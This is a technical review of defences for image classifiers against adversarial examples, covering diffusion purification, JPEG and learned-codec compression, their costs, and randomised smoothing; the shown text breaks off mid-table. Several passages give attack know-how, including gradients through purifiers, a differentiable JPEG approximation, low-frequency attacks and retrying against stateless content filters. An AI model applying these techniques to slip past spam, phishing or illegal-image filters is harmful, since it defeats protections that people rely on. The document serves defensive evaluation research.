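Purification cleans the input and leaves the classifier unchanged. A diffusion model redraws each incoming image, ideally without the attacker's changes, and the classifier receives only the redrawn copy. A company can put a public diffusion model in front of a classifier it already owns, and it doesn't have to guess which kind of attack to train against, but running the purifier adds to the cost of every query. Researchers also use diffusion models to purify training data and to remove noise in certified defences, but most work on purification concerns queries to a finished classifier.

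### Adding noise and taking it away

Nie and colleagues set the pattern in 2022 with a method called DiffPure:

1. Add random noise to the image, up to a chosen level.
2. Remove the noise in many small steps. In each one, the diffusion model estimates the clean image, and the purifier moves the noisy image slightly towards that estimate.
3. Classify the result.

A single formula adds the noise:

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\epsilon$$

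The image is $x$, the random noise is $\epsilon$, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the noise level rises. In DiffPure's setting for CIFAR-10, $\alpha$ is about 0.9. The noise then typically shifts a pixel by about 41 brightness levels, while an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move it by at most 8. The noise hides changes that small, so denoising tends to remove them too.

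More noise hides more of the attack. Nie and colleagues proved that clean and attacked images become harder to tell apart as the noise level rises. Unfortunately, so do labradors and otters. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, quote a formula from earlier work for the chance that an ideal purifier turns the input $x$ into the image $\hat{x}$:

$$\Pr(\hat{x}\mid x)\;\propto\; p(\hat{x})\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\alpha\,\lVert\hat{x}-x\rVert^2}{2(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

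The factor $p(\hat{x})$ is larger for images that look natural, and the exponential is larger for images close to the input. With little noise, $\alpha$ is near 1, the exponential dominates, and the purifier returns the input with the attack still in it. With a lot of noise, $\alpha$ is near 0 and the purifier may return a natural image of something else.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, measured clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as they raised the noise from level 30 to level 300 of the model's 1,000. Clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose until about level 200 and then fell too.

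### The price of one image

Each denoising step is a forward pass through the diffusion model, and the steps must run in sequence. Compute and waiting time therefore grow in proportion to the number of steps. Some methods also repeat the whole procedure. Lee and Kim's defence for ImageNet adds and removes noise eight times, using more noise in the later rounds, for a total of 620 steps.

*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) timed several purifiers on one ImageNet image using one H100. The last column is again based on a rent of $3 an hour.

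| Method | Denoising steps | Seconds per image | Cost per million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NADD | 29 | 1.08 | $900 |
| DiffPure | 100 | 4.13 | $3,400 |
| Lee and Kim, one round | 200 | 15.88 | $13,200 |
| Lee and Kim, eight rounds | 620 | 46.98 | $39,200 |

Classifying the image afterwards takes a few milliseconds, so purification takes up nearly all the processing time. Even the fastest of these methods is too slow for a car's camera. A learned image codec, which compresses and restores an image without a long series of steps, is much faster.

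Some of these timings are probably too low. DiffPure's published setting for ImageNet uses 150 steps, which would take about six seconds at the measured speed. Lee and Kim averaged ten runs of their defence for each image, and 620 steps is only one run, so the full defence could take nearly eight minutes if the runs went one after another. For NADD, an appendix lists 2.5 seconds for an ImageNet image at 20 time steps but doesn't name the hardware, so a buyer should time the method before relying on the figure of 1.08 seconds.

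Processing many images together reduces the time per image. On an A100, the H100's predecessor, Kassis and colleagues took about 7 seconds to purify one ImageNet image and about 25 seconds to purify a batch of eight, or roughly 3 seconds each. The saving was far greater for the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, where one image took 5.29 seconds and a batch of 128 took 26.53 seconds, or about 0.2 seconds each.

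### More noise in fewer steps

NADD (Noise-Amplified Diffusion Defence) saves time mostly by using a newer diffusion model that needs fewer steps. Its other changes are meant to let it add more noise without losing the image. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph of a panda. An older purifier began to lose the bamboo stick at a moderate noise level, and at four times that level it no longer produced a recognisable panda.

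Their remedy is to pull the image back towards the input during the early denoising steps. Pulling it all the way back would restore the attack, so NADD instead pulls it towards a random point a short distance from the input and stops before the last steps. When Nguyen and colleagues kept pulling until the end, robust accuracy fell almost to zero because the purifier rebuilt the attacker's changes. NADD also adds a little fresh noise at each denoising step.

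On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 classifier and a budget of 4/255, NADD has 76.23% clean accuracy and 44.23% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Nguyen and colleagues call the robust accuracy a record, comparing it with 42.15% for Lee and Kim's defence and 38.71% for DiffPure.

The comparison favours NADD, because the two older figures come from Lee and Kim's paper, which used a different attack. Lee and Kim used projected gradient descent (PGD) with the gradient averaged over 20 random purifications, which is usually stronger against purifiers than AutoAttack. Nguyen and colleagues ran both attacks on CIFAR-10, where NADD scored 71.09% under AutoAttack and 59.52% under averaged PGD. A similar gap on ImageNet would put NADD below the other two defences.

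The adversarially trained models in the comparison are also old, and the best of them has 39.11% robust accuracy. Larger, newer ones on RobustBench score above 55%. Adversarially trained models don't need a purifier, so NADD's speed is an advance over other purifiers but not over adversarial training.

Lee and Kim's eight rounds of purification took 11 times as long as DiffPure and gained only 3.4 percentage points of robust accuracy on ImageNet. Averaging over more runs, which multiplies the computation again, raised clean accuracy in their tests but left robust accuracy about the same.

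### Getting a gradient through the purifier

When a purifier sits in front of the classifier, PGD has to compute gradients back through every denoising step. The usual software keeps each step's intermediate results in memory until the backward pass. DiffPure uses 100 steps, and Lee and Kim filled the memory of a 40-gigabyte chip with only 20 steps on small images.

Researchers have tried several ways round the memory limit:

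- Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real purifier forwards but replaces it with something simpler, often a function that changes nothing, when computing the gradient.
- The adjoint method recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards in time. It is exact in theory, but numerical errors build up in practice.
- A surrogate process removes the same amount of noise in fewer, longer steps, so that the whole computation fits in memory.
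- Checkpointing saves only the image after each step and recomputes the rest when needed. It gives the exact gradient in return for additional computing time.

Because the purifier draws new noise each time, attackers also average the gradients from several purifications, which multiplies the cost again.

The choice of method has an enormous effect on the measured robustness. Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255:

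| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.45% |
| PGD with adjoint gradients | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack with surrogate gradients | 63.60% |
| PGD with surrogate gradients | 46.84% |

DiffPure was the same in every row. The accuracy of GDMP, a guided variant that steers the redrawn image towards the input, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% under PGD with surrogate gradients. Guidance improved clean accuracy but made the purifier less robust, presumably because it also steers the image back towards the attack.

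Lee and Kim also tested purification combined with adversarial training, and found that the two together gave less protection than adversarial training alone. Robust accuracy fell from 69.03% to 58.24% when they put a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier, and to 52.97% when they doubled the number of noise steps.

### Errors in the attacks

Even attacks that were supposed to use exact gradients often did not. Kassis and colleagues examined earlier checkpointing code and found several faults. In some programs, rounding caused steps to be recomputed at slightly different times from the original ones. On a test image with DiffPure's usual setting, the resulting error was as large as the gradient itself. Attacks on guided purifiers ignored the input's influence on the guidance, which made the error many times larger than the correct gradient. Other attacks averaged over too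 few purifications, typically 10 or 20, although the variation between gradient estimates kept falling until about 64.

Their toolkit, DiffBreak, corrects these faults. It also runs many purifications of the same image in parallel, which makes averaging more affordable.

Kassis and colleagues argue that the weakness lies in the principle of purification as well as in the code. The denoiser is itself a neural network, so a carefully altered input can push each of its steps slightly off course. This undermines the reasoning of purification's supporters, who held that the output must be a natural image, which the classifier should get right. Kassis and colleagues prove that an ordinary gradient attack on the whole system automatically pushes the steps off course, shifting the purifier's outputs towards images that the classifier gets wrong. The proof describes what the attack optimises but does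 not guarantee that it will succeed, and the evidence that it does comes from experiments.

One comparison is with DiffHammer, an earlier attack designed for purifiers. It assumes that only some of the random paths through the purifier are vulnerable and that gradients from the others mislead the attacker, so it concentrates on the vulnerable ones. DiffHammer also introduced a stricter test, in which the attack succeeds if any of ten purifications leads to a wrong answer. The test is meant to represent someone who can retry a login several times before the system blocks them.

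Kassis and colleagues found that DiffHammer's code computed gradients for long steps but applied them to images from short ones. They repeated its tests with correct gradients on 256 CIFAR-10 images. These are the robust accuracies with a budget of 8/255 and ten purifications:

| Attack | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack, original DiffHammer tests | 36.91% | 31.05% |
| DiffHammer, original tests | 22.66% | 27.54% |
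| Standard attack, corrected gradients | 17.19% | 7.03% |
| DiffHammer, corrected gradients | 10.16% | 7.81% |

Kassis and colleagues conclude that special attacks on purifiers are unnecessary and treat the remaining differences as chance. That seems too strong for DiffPure, where the difference of seven percentage points is 18 of the 256 images, more than chance would usually produce. Either way, an ordinary attack with correct gradients and ten tries defeats both purifiers on more than four images in five.

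ImageNet gave similar results. With perturbations of up to 4/255 and eight purifications, the lowest robust accuracy for each combination of purifier and classifier was between 12% and 21%. Nguyen and colleagues report no test of this kind for NADD, so its 44.23% can't be compared with these figures.

### Submitting the same image again

The number of tries matters because a random purifier can produce a different result each time it receives the same image. If one purification of an attacked image leads to the right answer with probability $p$, all $M$ purifications do so with probability $p^M$, and the attacker succeeds at least once with probability $1-p^M$.

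If $p$ is 0.8, a single try succeeds 20% of the time. With ten tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. To keep that chance below 5%, the defence would need a $p$ of about 0.995.

The tries are independent because the defence draws fresh noise for every query. A defender could instead compute the noise from the image file, so that the same file always gets the same answer, but the attacker could still get a new draw by changing one pixel by one brightness level.

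A published robust accuracy should not be used as $p$ in the formula, because it is an average over images and $p$ applies to a single image. A defence with 80% robust accuracy might give the right answer 80% of the time on each image, in which case ten tries would usually defeat it. It could also always be right on 80% of the images and always wrong on the rest, in which case retrying would not help the attacker.

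Real purifiers fall between these extremes. In Kassis and colleagues' tests, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 35.16% when they checked one purification at each step of the attack, 17.19% when they checked ten, and 17.58% when they checked 128 under a slightly different version of the attack. So about one image in six seems to be safe however often the attacker tries, while many of the others survive a single try only by luck.

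How much this matters depends on the service. A bank can lock an account after a few failed attempts, but Kassis and colleagues point out that filters for spam, phishing or illegal images often keep no record of earlier attempts, so an attacker can submit the same picture as often as they like.

### Taking a majority vote

The obvious remedy is to purify each image several times and take the most common answer. If a single purification is right 80% of the time, a vote over 11 copies is wrong about 1.2% of the time, even if every wrong answer is the same. An attacker who submits an image ten times then succeeds at least once about 11% of the time, compared with 89% without the vote.

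Majority voting protects against attacks that occasionally succeed by luck, but it helps only when most purifications give the right answer. If the attacker lowers $p$, the chance that a single purification gives the right answer, to 0.4, a vote over 11 copies is right about 25% of the time, which is worse than using one purification.

Kassis and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10:

| Copies | DiffPure, robust accuracy | GDMP, robust accuracy | Seconds per image on an A100 |
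|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.16% | 8.59% | 5.29 |
| 10 | 39.45% | 16.80% | 6.54 |
| 128 | 47.72% | 32.81% | 26.53 |

Clean accuracy also rose, from 89.06% to 92.19% for DiffPure. But even with 128 copies, the attack succeeded on more than half of the images.

Purifying ten copies adds almost nothing to the figure in the last column because a single small image leaves most of the chip idle. A busy service would fill that capacity with other customers' images, so a vote over *N* copies, which takes *N* times the computation, would cost about *N* times as much. ImageNet images fill the chip much sooner, and Kassis and colleagues could fit only eight copies on it at once.

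They also found an attack that defeats the vote. Ordinary attacks change neighbouring pixels independently, which produces fine-grained patterns that the purifier's noise easily hides. Their low-frequency attack passes the image through adjustable smoothing filters, so that neighbouring pixels change together. Instead of using the usual perturbation budget, it limits how different the image looks according to a perceptual measure. The attack reduced robust accuracy under majority voting to 0–3.13% on CIFAR-10 and 0–0.39% on ImageNet.

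These figures don't measure robustness at 8/255, since the attack may change some pixels by more than that. A buyer should still take them seriously, because real attackers need not keep to that limit. When Kassis and colleagues combined DiffPure with an adversarially trained classifier, the low-frequency attack still reduced its accuracy to 0.78%.

### Optimising the image instead

Some later defences drop the single pass of adding and removing noise. They start from the incoming image and adjust it repeatedly, using the diffusion model to judge what a natural version would look like. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, do this at two or three noise levels at once. The denoised image from the higher noise level has lost more of the attack, and the one from the lower level has kept more detail. TARO combines them into a target:

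$$\text{target} = u_{\text{coarse}} + \gamma\,(u_{\text{fine}}-u_{\text{coarse}})$$

Here $u_{\text{coarse}}$ comes from the higher noise level and $u_{\text{fine}}$ from the lower one. With $\gamma = 1$, the target is the finer image. In the paper's tests at 8/255, the best setting was $\gamma = 1.5$, which exaggerates the difference between the two images. TARO moves the input towards the target, computes a new target and repeats.

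In the main CIFAR-10 results, robust accuracy is 88.27% with two noise levels and 88.57% with three, only about five percentage points below clean accuracy. But the attack used to measure this takes a single step to approximate the gradient through the repeated adjustments. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack with gradients through the whole process, robust accuracy with two noise levels fell to 71.09%. They tested only 128 images, so the true figure could easily be eight points higher or lower.

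A hybrid version scored higher, at 87.50% under the same full attack. It adds a second network, trained on adversarial examples to model the changes attackers tend to make. An earlier defence by the same researchers, AAOpt, uses such a network without TARO's multiple noise levels and scored 85.54%. Most of the hybrid's advantage therefore seems to come from the learned model of attacks. This weakens one of the main arguments for purification, that the defender doesn't need to know the attack in advance.

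The hybrid also achieved 90.10% robust accuracy against Kassis and colleagues' low-frequency attack, in three trials on 64 images each. An ordinary diffusion purifier scored 0% in the same test. This is the best evidence so far that purification can withstand strong attacks, although it comes from the defence's inventors.

There is good reason to wait for outside tests. Wesego and Rooshenas re-tested CLIPure, another defence that adjusts the image repeatedly. Each adjustment uses a gradient, so an attacker needs the gradient of a gradient, which the programming library PyTorch discards by default. When they corrected this, CLIPure's robust accuracy fell from the published 91.1% to 0%. Kassis and colleagues found a similar drop for the purifier MimicDiffusion, from 92.67% to 2.73%, when they used correct gradients and repeated tries.

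TARO also takes a lot of computation to run. Each adjustment requires one pass through the diffusion model per noise level for every random copy of the image, and the main tests used 20 copies. The two-level version therefore makes 40 passes per adjustment, more than the 29 that NADD uses for an entire image. Wesego and Rooshenas list slower answers among TARO's limitations, and note that its settings must be chosen carefully for each kind of attack. Without additional stabilisation, the two-level version scored only 69.21% when the attack limited the combined size of all changes instead of the change per pixel.

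### Whether a slow defence slows the attacker

Purification slows attacks as well as queries, so one might argue that the added computation is part of the protection. An attacker must run purification many times, with a backward pass each time. Lee and Kim needed almost ten days on one A100 for a single evaluation with 30 denoising steps, or nearly half an hour per image if it covered their usual 512 test images.

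Half an hour of computing costs little, however. Kassis and colleagues' attack on ImageNet used up to 100 steps, each with two batches of eight purifications, and each batch took about 75 seconds. That is at most about four hours of computing per image, or $12.50 at $3 an hour. At the speed Kassis and colleagues measured, the defender pays about 0.6 cents to purify one query. After about 2,100 queries, the defender has spent more than the attacker spends on one image, and the defender keeps paying for as long as the service runs.

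Attackers would also prepare adversarial examples in advance, because, as Kassis and colleagues note, purification is too slow to create them in real time, and a delay of a few hours hardly matters offline. They can then submit the finished image repeatedly. They may also reduce the computation by using a surrogate process with fewer steps, which Lee and Kim found nearly as effective as exact gradients on a simplified version of DiffPure.

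The added cost could still deter someone who needs thousands of different images and earns little from each, since 10,000 images at $12.50 apiece would cost $125,000. It would not deter someone who needs only one image to get past an identity check.

Slowness more reliably affects the people who test the defence. They try fewer images, average over fewer purifications and stop the attack earlier, which can make a defence look stronger than it is or leave its robustness uncertain. DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 appeared to be above 70% until researchers used enough computing time, and corrected enough code, to show that it was lower. A determined attacker needs to succeed on only a few images and can use much more computing time on each.

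## Compressing inputs before classification

Compressing an image and reopening it also gives the classifier a slightly different copy, and takes a tiny fraction of the time a diffusion model needs. Many services already compress images to save space.

### How JPEG removes small changes

JPEG compression has four main steps:

1. Separate brightness from colour, and halve the resolution of the colour in each direction.
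2. Divide the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels.
3. Rewrite each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. A number called a coefficient gives the strength of each pattern.
4. Divide each coefficient by a number from a fixed table, and round the result to a whole number.

To open the file, the software multiplies by the same table and reverses the other steps. Most of the loss comes from the rounding. The table has larger divisors for finer patterns, so fine detail loses the most.

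At quality 75, the brightness divisor is 8 for the flat tone and about 50 for the finest pattern. Suppose an attacker randomly brightens or darkens each pixel by 4 levels, which typically changes every coefficient by about 4. In a smooth patch of sky, the finest coefficient goes from 0 to 4, and 4 divided by 50 rounds back to 0, so that part of the attack disappears. The same change to the flat tone is half a rounding step and often survives.

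Compression adds very little computation. Even without the usual shortcuts, the wave transform and its inverse take about 20 million operations on a 224-by-224-pixel image, compared with about 8 billion for a ResNet-50 classifier.

The larger cost is lost accuracy on clean images. In *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, Shin and Song tested a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. It classified 70.7% of the originals correctly, 66.3% after compression at quality 75 and 60.2% at quality 25. If each wrong answer costs one cent, the extra errors at quality 75 cost $440 per million queries.

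### Making JPEG differentiable

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, found that JPEG compression partly countered four attacks, and that it worked much better if the classifier was trained on compressed images. But they called it a weak defence when the attacker could make new adversarial examples against that classifier, even without knowing about the JPEG step. They preferred methods that were random as well as hard to differentiate, such as rebuilding the image from patches of clean photographs.

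JPEG isn't random, so its only obstacle to a gradient attack is the rounding. A rounded number stays the same under most small changes, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. Shin and Song replaced rounding with a smooth approximation:

$$\lfloor x\rceil_{\text{approx}} = \lfloor x\rceil + (x-\lfloor x\rceil)^3$$

Here $\lfloor x\rceil$ is $x$ rounded to the nearest whole number. The approximation is always within 0.125 of the true value and has a usable slope almost everywhere. The attacker computes gradients through the approximation, then submits the image to the real JPEG software.

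The table shows the classifier's accuracy under a ten-step attack similar to projected gradient descent (PGD), with a budget of 3/255:

| Attack | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | 66.3% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
| Unaware of JPEG | 0.2% | 9.5% | 30.4% | 44.2% |
| Designed for quality 50 | 23.3% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 45.9% |
| Designed for all four cases | 1.0% | 1.1% | 4.6% | 10.6% |

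Keeping the quality level secret or changing it at random doesn't help a defender much. An attack designed for one level transfers poorly to another, but a single attack can target several levels at once, as the last row shows. Shin and Song did this by combining the gradients from all four cases, giving more weight to those that the image did not yet fool.

JPEG compression may work better against other kinds of attack. *DRIFT* (2026) describes an attack that puts an altered patch in the view of a model controlling a robot. Compression at quality 50 cut the attack's success rate to 2%, and an attacker who took the compression into account raised it only to 28.7%. This was a brief test of a simple defence, so a more thorough attack might succeed more often.

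It also matters whether compression happens before or after the attack. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, studied attackers who alter an image after compression. On CIFAR-100, a single-step attack reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 23.4% on ordinary images and 8.5% on compressed ones. Some of the difference probably arises because compression removes detail that the classifier uses. A service that relies on compression should therefore compress images on its own server, just before classification. If a phone app compresses the photograph before uploading it, an attacker can change the compressed version.

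### Learned codecs and realism

A codec compresses and restores data. In a learned codec, one neural network turns the image into a compact set of rounded numbers and another rebuilds the image from them. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) argues that learned codecs should protect classifiers better than JPEG, because strong JPEG compression leaves blocky marks that natural photographs don't have.

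A follow-up from the same research group at ETH Zürich is the most thorough test of compression as a defence. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, distinguish two aims in training a codec:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{rate} + \lambda\,\mathcal{D} - \beta\,\mathcal{R}$$

The rate is the number of bits in the compressed file, which hardly matters here because the defender restores the image immediately. Distortion, $\mathcal{D}$, is the average difference between the restored image and the original. Realism, $\mathcal{R}$, measures how closely restored images as a group resemble natural photographs. The weights λ and β set the balance among these three terms.

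Low distortion and realism can conflict. If compression has removed the exact texture of a tree's leaves, a codec trained for low distortion tends to produce a blur, which is never very far from the original. A codec trained for realism generates plausible leaves, so the result looks like a photograph of a tree even though most of the leaves are in the wrong place.

Räber and colleagues suggest that realism should help a classifier because the restored image looks like its training images and the invented detail covers up what remains of the attack. However, *NIC-RobustBench* (2025) reports that attacks disturb the output of generative codecs more than that of other codecs, perhaps because a small change can shift how a generative codec represents the whole image. That benchmark measured image quality, though, and a classifier may still correctly label a tree that looks visibly different.

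### The tests on ImageNet

Räber and colleagues tested several codecs by compressing images before passing them to two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT). CRDR, the codec they studied most closely, has an adjustable realism setting, and the figures here are for the highest setting unless stated otherwise. Most tests used all 50,000 validation images.

They tried attackers with different amounts of knowledge:

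- The unaware attacker has the classifier's gradients but doesn't know that there is a codec. The paper calls this a black-box attack, though the attacker sees inside the classifier.
- A grey-box attacker can run the codec but can't compute gradients through it. One version pretends that the codec changes nothing when computing the gradient (the identity approximation). Another trains a network called a U-Net to imitate the codec and uses the U-Net's gradients.
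- A white-box attacker computes gradients through the codec itself, or through a smooth version of JPEG. Against CRDR, the attacker can also take gradients from the codec at a different realism setting, which sometimes works better.

These are the ResNet-50's accuracies:

| Attack | JPEG, 4/255 | JPEG, 8/255 | CRDR, 4/255 | CRDR, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.30% | 70.30% | 61.72% | 61.72% |
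| Unaware of the codec | 65.68% | 60.76% | 59.80% | 57.36% |
| Identity approximation | 18.70% | 10.01% | 56.36% | 50.77% |
| U-Net imitation | 5.19% | 0.24% | 47.62% | 26.64% |
| Gradients through the codec | 8.72% | 5.19% | 35.88% | 23.92% |
| Gradients at another realism setting | – | – | 34.50% | 21.18% |

JPEG looks like a better defence than CRDR as long as the attacker is unaware of it. It no longer looks better once the attacker uses the identity approximation, which takes only one extra step of reasoning and no knowledge of how JPEG works. Against the strongest attacks, accuracy at 4/255 is 5.19% with JPEG and 34.50% with CRDR, and at 8/255 it is 0.24% with JPEG and 21.18% with CRDR.

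On the vision transformer, JPEG was much weaker even against the unaware attacker, with 36.86% accuracy at 4/255 and 15.34% at 8/255. CRDR kept 62.30% and 57.43%. The strongest attacks reduced JPEG's accuracy to below 1% at both budgets, and CRDR's to 27.28% and 13.86%.

An attacker may not need to know which purifier a service uses. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*) made adversarial examples against a small diffusion purifier and tested them unchanged on other defences. At a perturbation size of 4/255, they succeeded against JPEG 82.2% of the time, compared with 19.4% for an ordinary attack on the classifier alone. Each image took 2.3 minutes to prepare. JPEG's good results against unaware attackers therefore depend on the attacker not having considered that there might be a purifier at all.

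### Why the identity approximation works on JPEG

By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input image is the classifier's gradient at the restored image multiplied by the derivative of the restored image with respect to the input. The identity approximation keeps the classifier's gradient but replaces the derivative with the identity, as if any change to the input changed the restored image by the same amount.

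That is roughly true for JPEG. Rounding turns a smooth slope into a staircase, where each stair is flat but the overall rise is the same. The approximation gives the average slope, which is more useful to an attacker than the true gradient of zero. However, an attacker who uses it wastes some of the perturbation budget on fine patterns that JPEG discards. The U-Net can learn which patterns survive, which may be why the attack using it did better, though that attack also ran for 100 steps instead of ten.

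A diffusion purifier regenerates the image, so a small change to the input can produce a different change in the output, which also varies with the noise. Wang and colleagues found that JPEG changed clean images only slightly, while diffusion purifiers made larger, structured changes. This fits the earlier finding that the identity approximation made DiffPure look far more robust than it was.

Imitation doesn't work well against diffusion either. Räber and colleagues trained a U-Net to copy Lee and Kim's purifier and used the copy to attack 100 images at 8/255. Accuracy was 68% before the attack and 69% after. They think the U-Net couldn't capture how much the purifier's output varies from one run to the next. CRDR gives the same output every time but also invents texture, and the identity approximation works poorly on it too.

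### Longer attacks and misleading gradients

Most of the attacks on CRDR had only ten steps. When Räber and colleagues ran longer ones on 5,000 images, its accuracy fell a long way:

| Attack steps | CRDR, 4/255 | CRDR, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.10% | 24.36% |
| 50 | 23.30% | 10.86% |
| 100 | 20.84% | 8.86% |
| 400 | 19.22% | 6.46% |

At 4/255, accuracy had nearly stopped falling by 400 steps. 19.22% is therefore a better guide to CRDR's robustness than 34.50%, but it may still be too high. Räber and colleagues found signs that CRDR hides some useful gradients, a problem that standard PGD doesn't fully overcome.

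Realism still made a difference. At the lowest realism setting, accuracy after 400 steps at 4/255 was 7.68%. Part of the gap arises because realistic images are easier to classify even without an attack, with 62.02% clean accuracy at high realism and 46.14% at low. High realism also preserved a larger share of clean accuracy under attack, about 31% compared with 17%. Realism isn't the only factor, though. In the main tests at 4/255, ELIC, a codec trained for low distortion, kept 16.43% accuracy under the strongest attack, while HiFiC, which was trained for realism, kept 11.83%.

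Even a long attack can make a defence look much more robust than it is, as happened with another codec, Hyperprior. After 400 steps using Hyperprior's own gradients, accuracy was still 78.92%. Replacing those gradients with random noise gave almost the same result, so they contained no useful information. The U-Net attack reduced accuracy to 0.98%.

Repeating the compression has a similar effect. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* had reported that several rounds made the defence stronger. With 50 rounds of JPEG at 8/255, accuracy was 67.92% when the attacker computed gradients through all 50 rounds, but 7.10% when the attacker computed them through only one. The extra rounds had made the attacker's gradients less useful without making the classifier safer.

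### Four times the cost or 7,200 times

Räber and colleagues timed CRDR and Lee and Kim's diffusion purifier on an RTX 3090 graphics card. For 100 images, the ResNet-50 took 0.5 seconds, CRDR 1.5 seconds and the diffusion purifier more than 60 minutes. Adding CRDR therefore multiplies the time per query by 4, and the diffusion purifier multiplies it by more than 7,200.

These ratios depend on the classifier. If the classifier took ten times as long, CRDR would add only 30% to the time. The diffusion figure may also be too low for the full defence because, judging by Nguyen and colleagues' timings, the hour probably covers only one of the ten runs that Lee and Kim average for each image.

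The paper compares the two defences at 4/255, where CRDR has 35.88% robust accuracy and the diffusion purifier has 42.15%. On these figures, CRDR gives up six points of robustness for an enormous saving. But Räber and colleagues took the diffusion figure from Lee and Kim's paper, which used a stronger attack. Räber and colleagues say the attack ran for ten iterations, but this is true only of their own attack on CRDR. Lee and Kim used 20 steps with averaged gradients. CRDR lost a third of its robust accuracy when the attack went from ten steps to 50, so attacking it for as many steps as the diffusion purifier would probably widen the gap. However, the corrected attacks of Kassis and colleagues suggest that the diffusion figure is also too high.

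Räber and colleagues also ran their own small test at 8/255. They cut the diffusion purifier to nine denoising steps so that the whole gradient would fit in memory, and attacked 64 images that it had classified correctly. Accuracy averaged 28.1% over the second half of a 100-step attack. Counting the images that the purifier gets wrong without an attack lowers this to 19.9%, compared with 8.86% for CRDR after the same number of steps. The purifier classified only 14.1% of the 64 images correctly at every step, or about 10% after the same adjustment, close to CRDR's figure. With so few images and a weakened purifier, the test can't show which defence is stronger.

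Compression saves computing time, but the loss of clean accuracy offsets much of that benefit. The ResNet-50 that Räber and colleagues used has a clean accuracy of about 80.6% without a codec, and CRDR lowers this by 19 percentage points. Lee and Kim's purifier has 70.74% clean accuracy on ImageNet (Räber and colleagues' table gives 66.21%), about five points below a typical older ResNet-50.

If the graphics card rents for 20 cents an hour and a wrong answer costs one cent, a million queries with CRDR cost less than a dollar in computing and about $1,900 in extra errors. With the diffusion purifier, they cost at least $2,000 in computing and about $500 in errors. The diffusion purifier is cheaper overall if each error costs more than about one and a half cents, though it still takes 36 seconds per image. The comparison is rough because the two classifiers were trained differently.

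### Adding a codec to a robust classifier

A codec works with any classifier, but its protection did not add to that of adversarial training in tests by Räber and colleagues. They put CRDR in front of 11 of the most robust ImageNet models on RobustBench, and accuracy fell for every model at every perturbation budget. One typical model fell from 58.40% to 53.34% at 4/255, and from 77.16% to 74.48% on clean images. Lee and Kim had found the same problem with diffusion. Räber and colleagues suggest that the codec may remove features that robust models rely on, or that these models have adapted too closely to the kind of noise PGD produces.

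A buyer could use the extra computation that CRDR needs to run a larger model instead. The typical model above is a ConvNeXt-B, which needs roughly four times the arithmetic of a ResNet-50, or about as much per query as a ResNet-50 with CRDR in front. In the same results, the ConvNeXt-B without a codec is 15 points more accurate than the ResNet-50 with CRDR on clean images and 22 points more accurate under PGD at 4/255.

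## Paying for a proven guarantee

The codec CRDR lost nearly half its measured robustness under a longer attack, and a better attack might reduce it further. Testing can only show that the attacks tried so far have failed. The proof behind a certified defence also covers attacks not yet invented, as long as they stay within its stated limit.

Papers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model is proven to classify correctly under any change up to a given size. A model's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under the strongest attack tried.

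### Randomised smoothing

The standard certified defence for large image classifiers is randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. If an attacker alters the image slightly, every noisy copy shifts by the same small distance. The new cloud of copies overlaps heavily with the old one, so a label that won by a wide margin must still win.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how far the attacker can go:

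$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

- $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.
- $p_A$ is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and $p_B$ is the same for the runner-up.
- $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)$ is 0 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28.
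- $R$ is the radius. No change smaller than this can alter the answer, where the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every number in the image (an ℓ2 limit).

The proof makes no assumptions about the classifier, so the method works with any model. Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it from a sample, takes a lower bound $\underline{p_A}$ that holds with 99.9% confidence, and assumes that all the other votes go to one other class. The formula then becomes $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$.

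Suppose that $\sigma$ is 0.5 and that 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies of a photograph are classified as "labrador". The true probability of that label is at least 0.890 with 99.9% confidence. $\Phi^{-1}(0.890)$ is about 1.23, and multiplying it by $\sigma$ gives a radius of 0.61. That covers a change of 15 brightness levels to each of 100 of the image's 150,000 numbers, or of 4 levels to each of 1,000.

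### The samples behind one certificate

Every noisy copy needs its own pass through the classifier. The table gives the radius for different numbers of copies, again with $\sigma$ at 0.5:

| Noisy copies | Radius if 90% agree | Radius if all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 1.23 |
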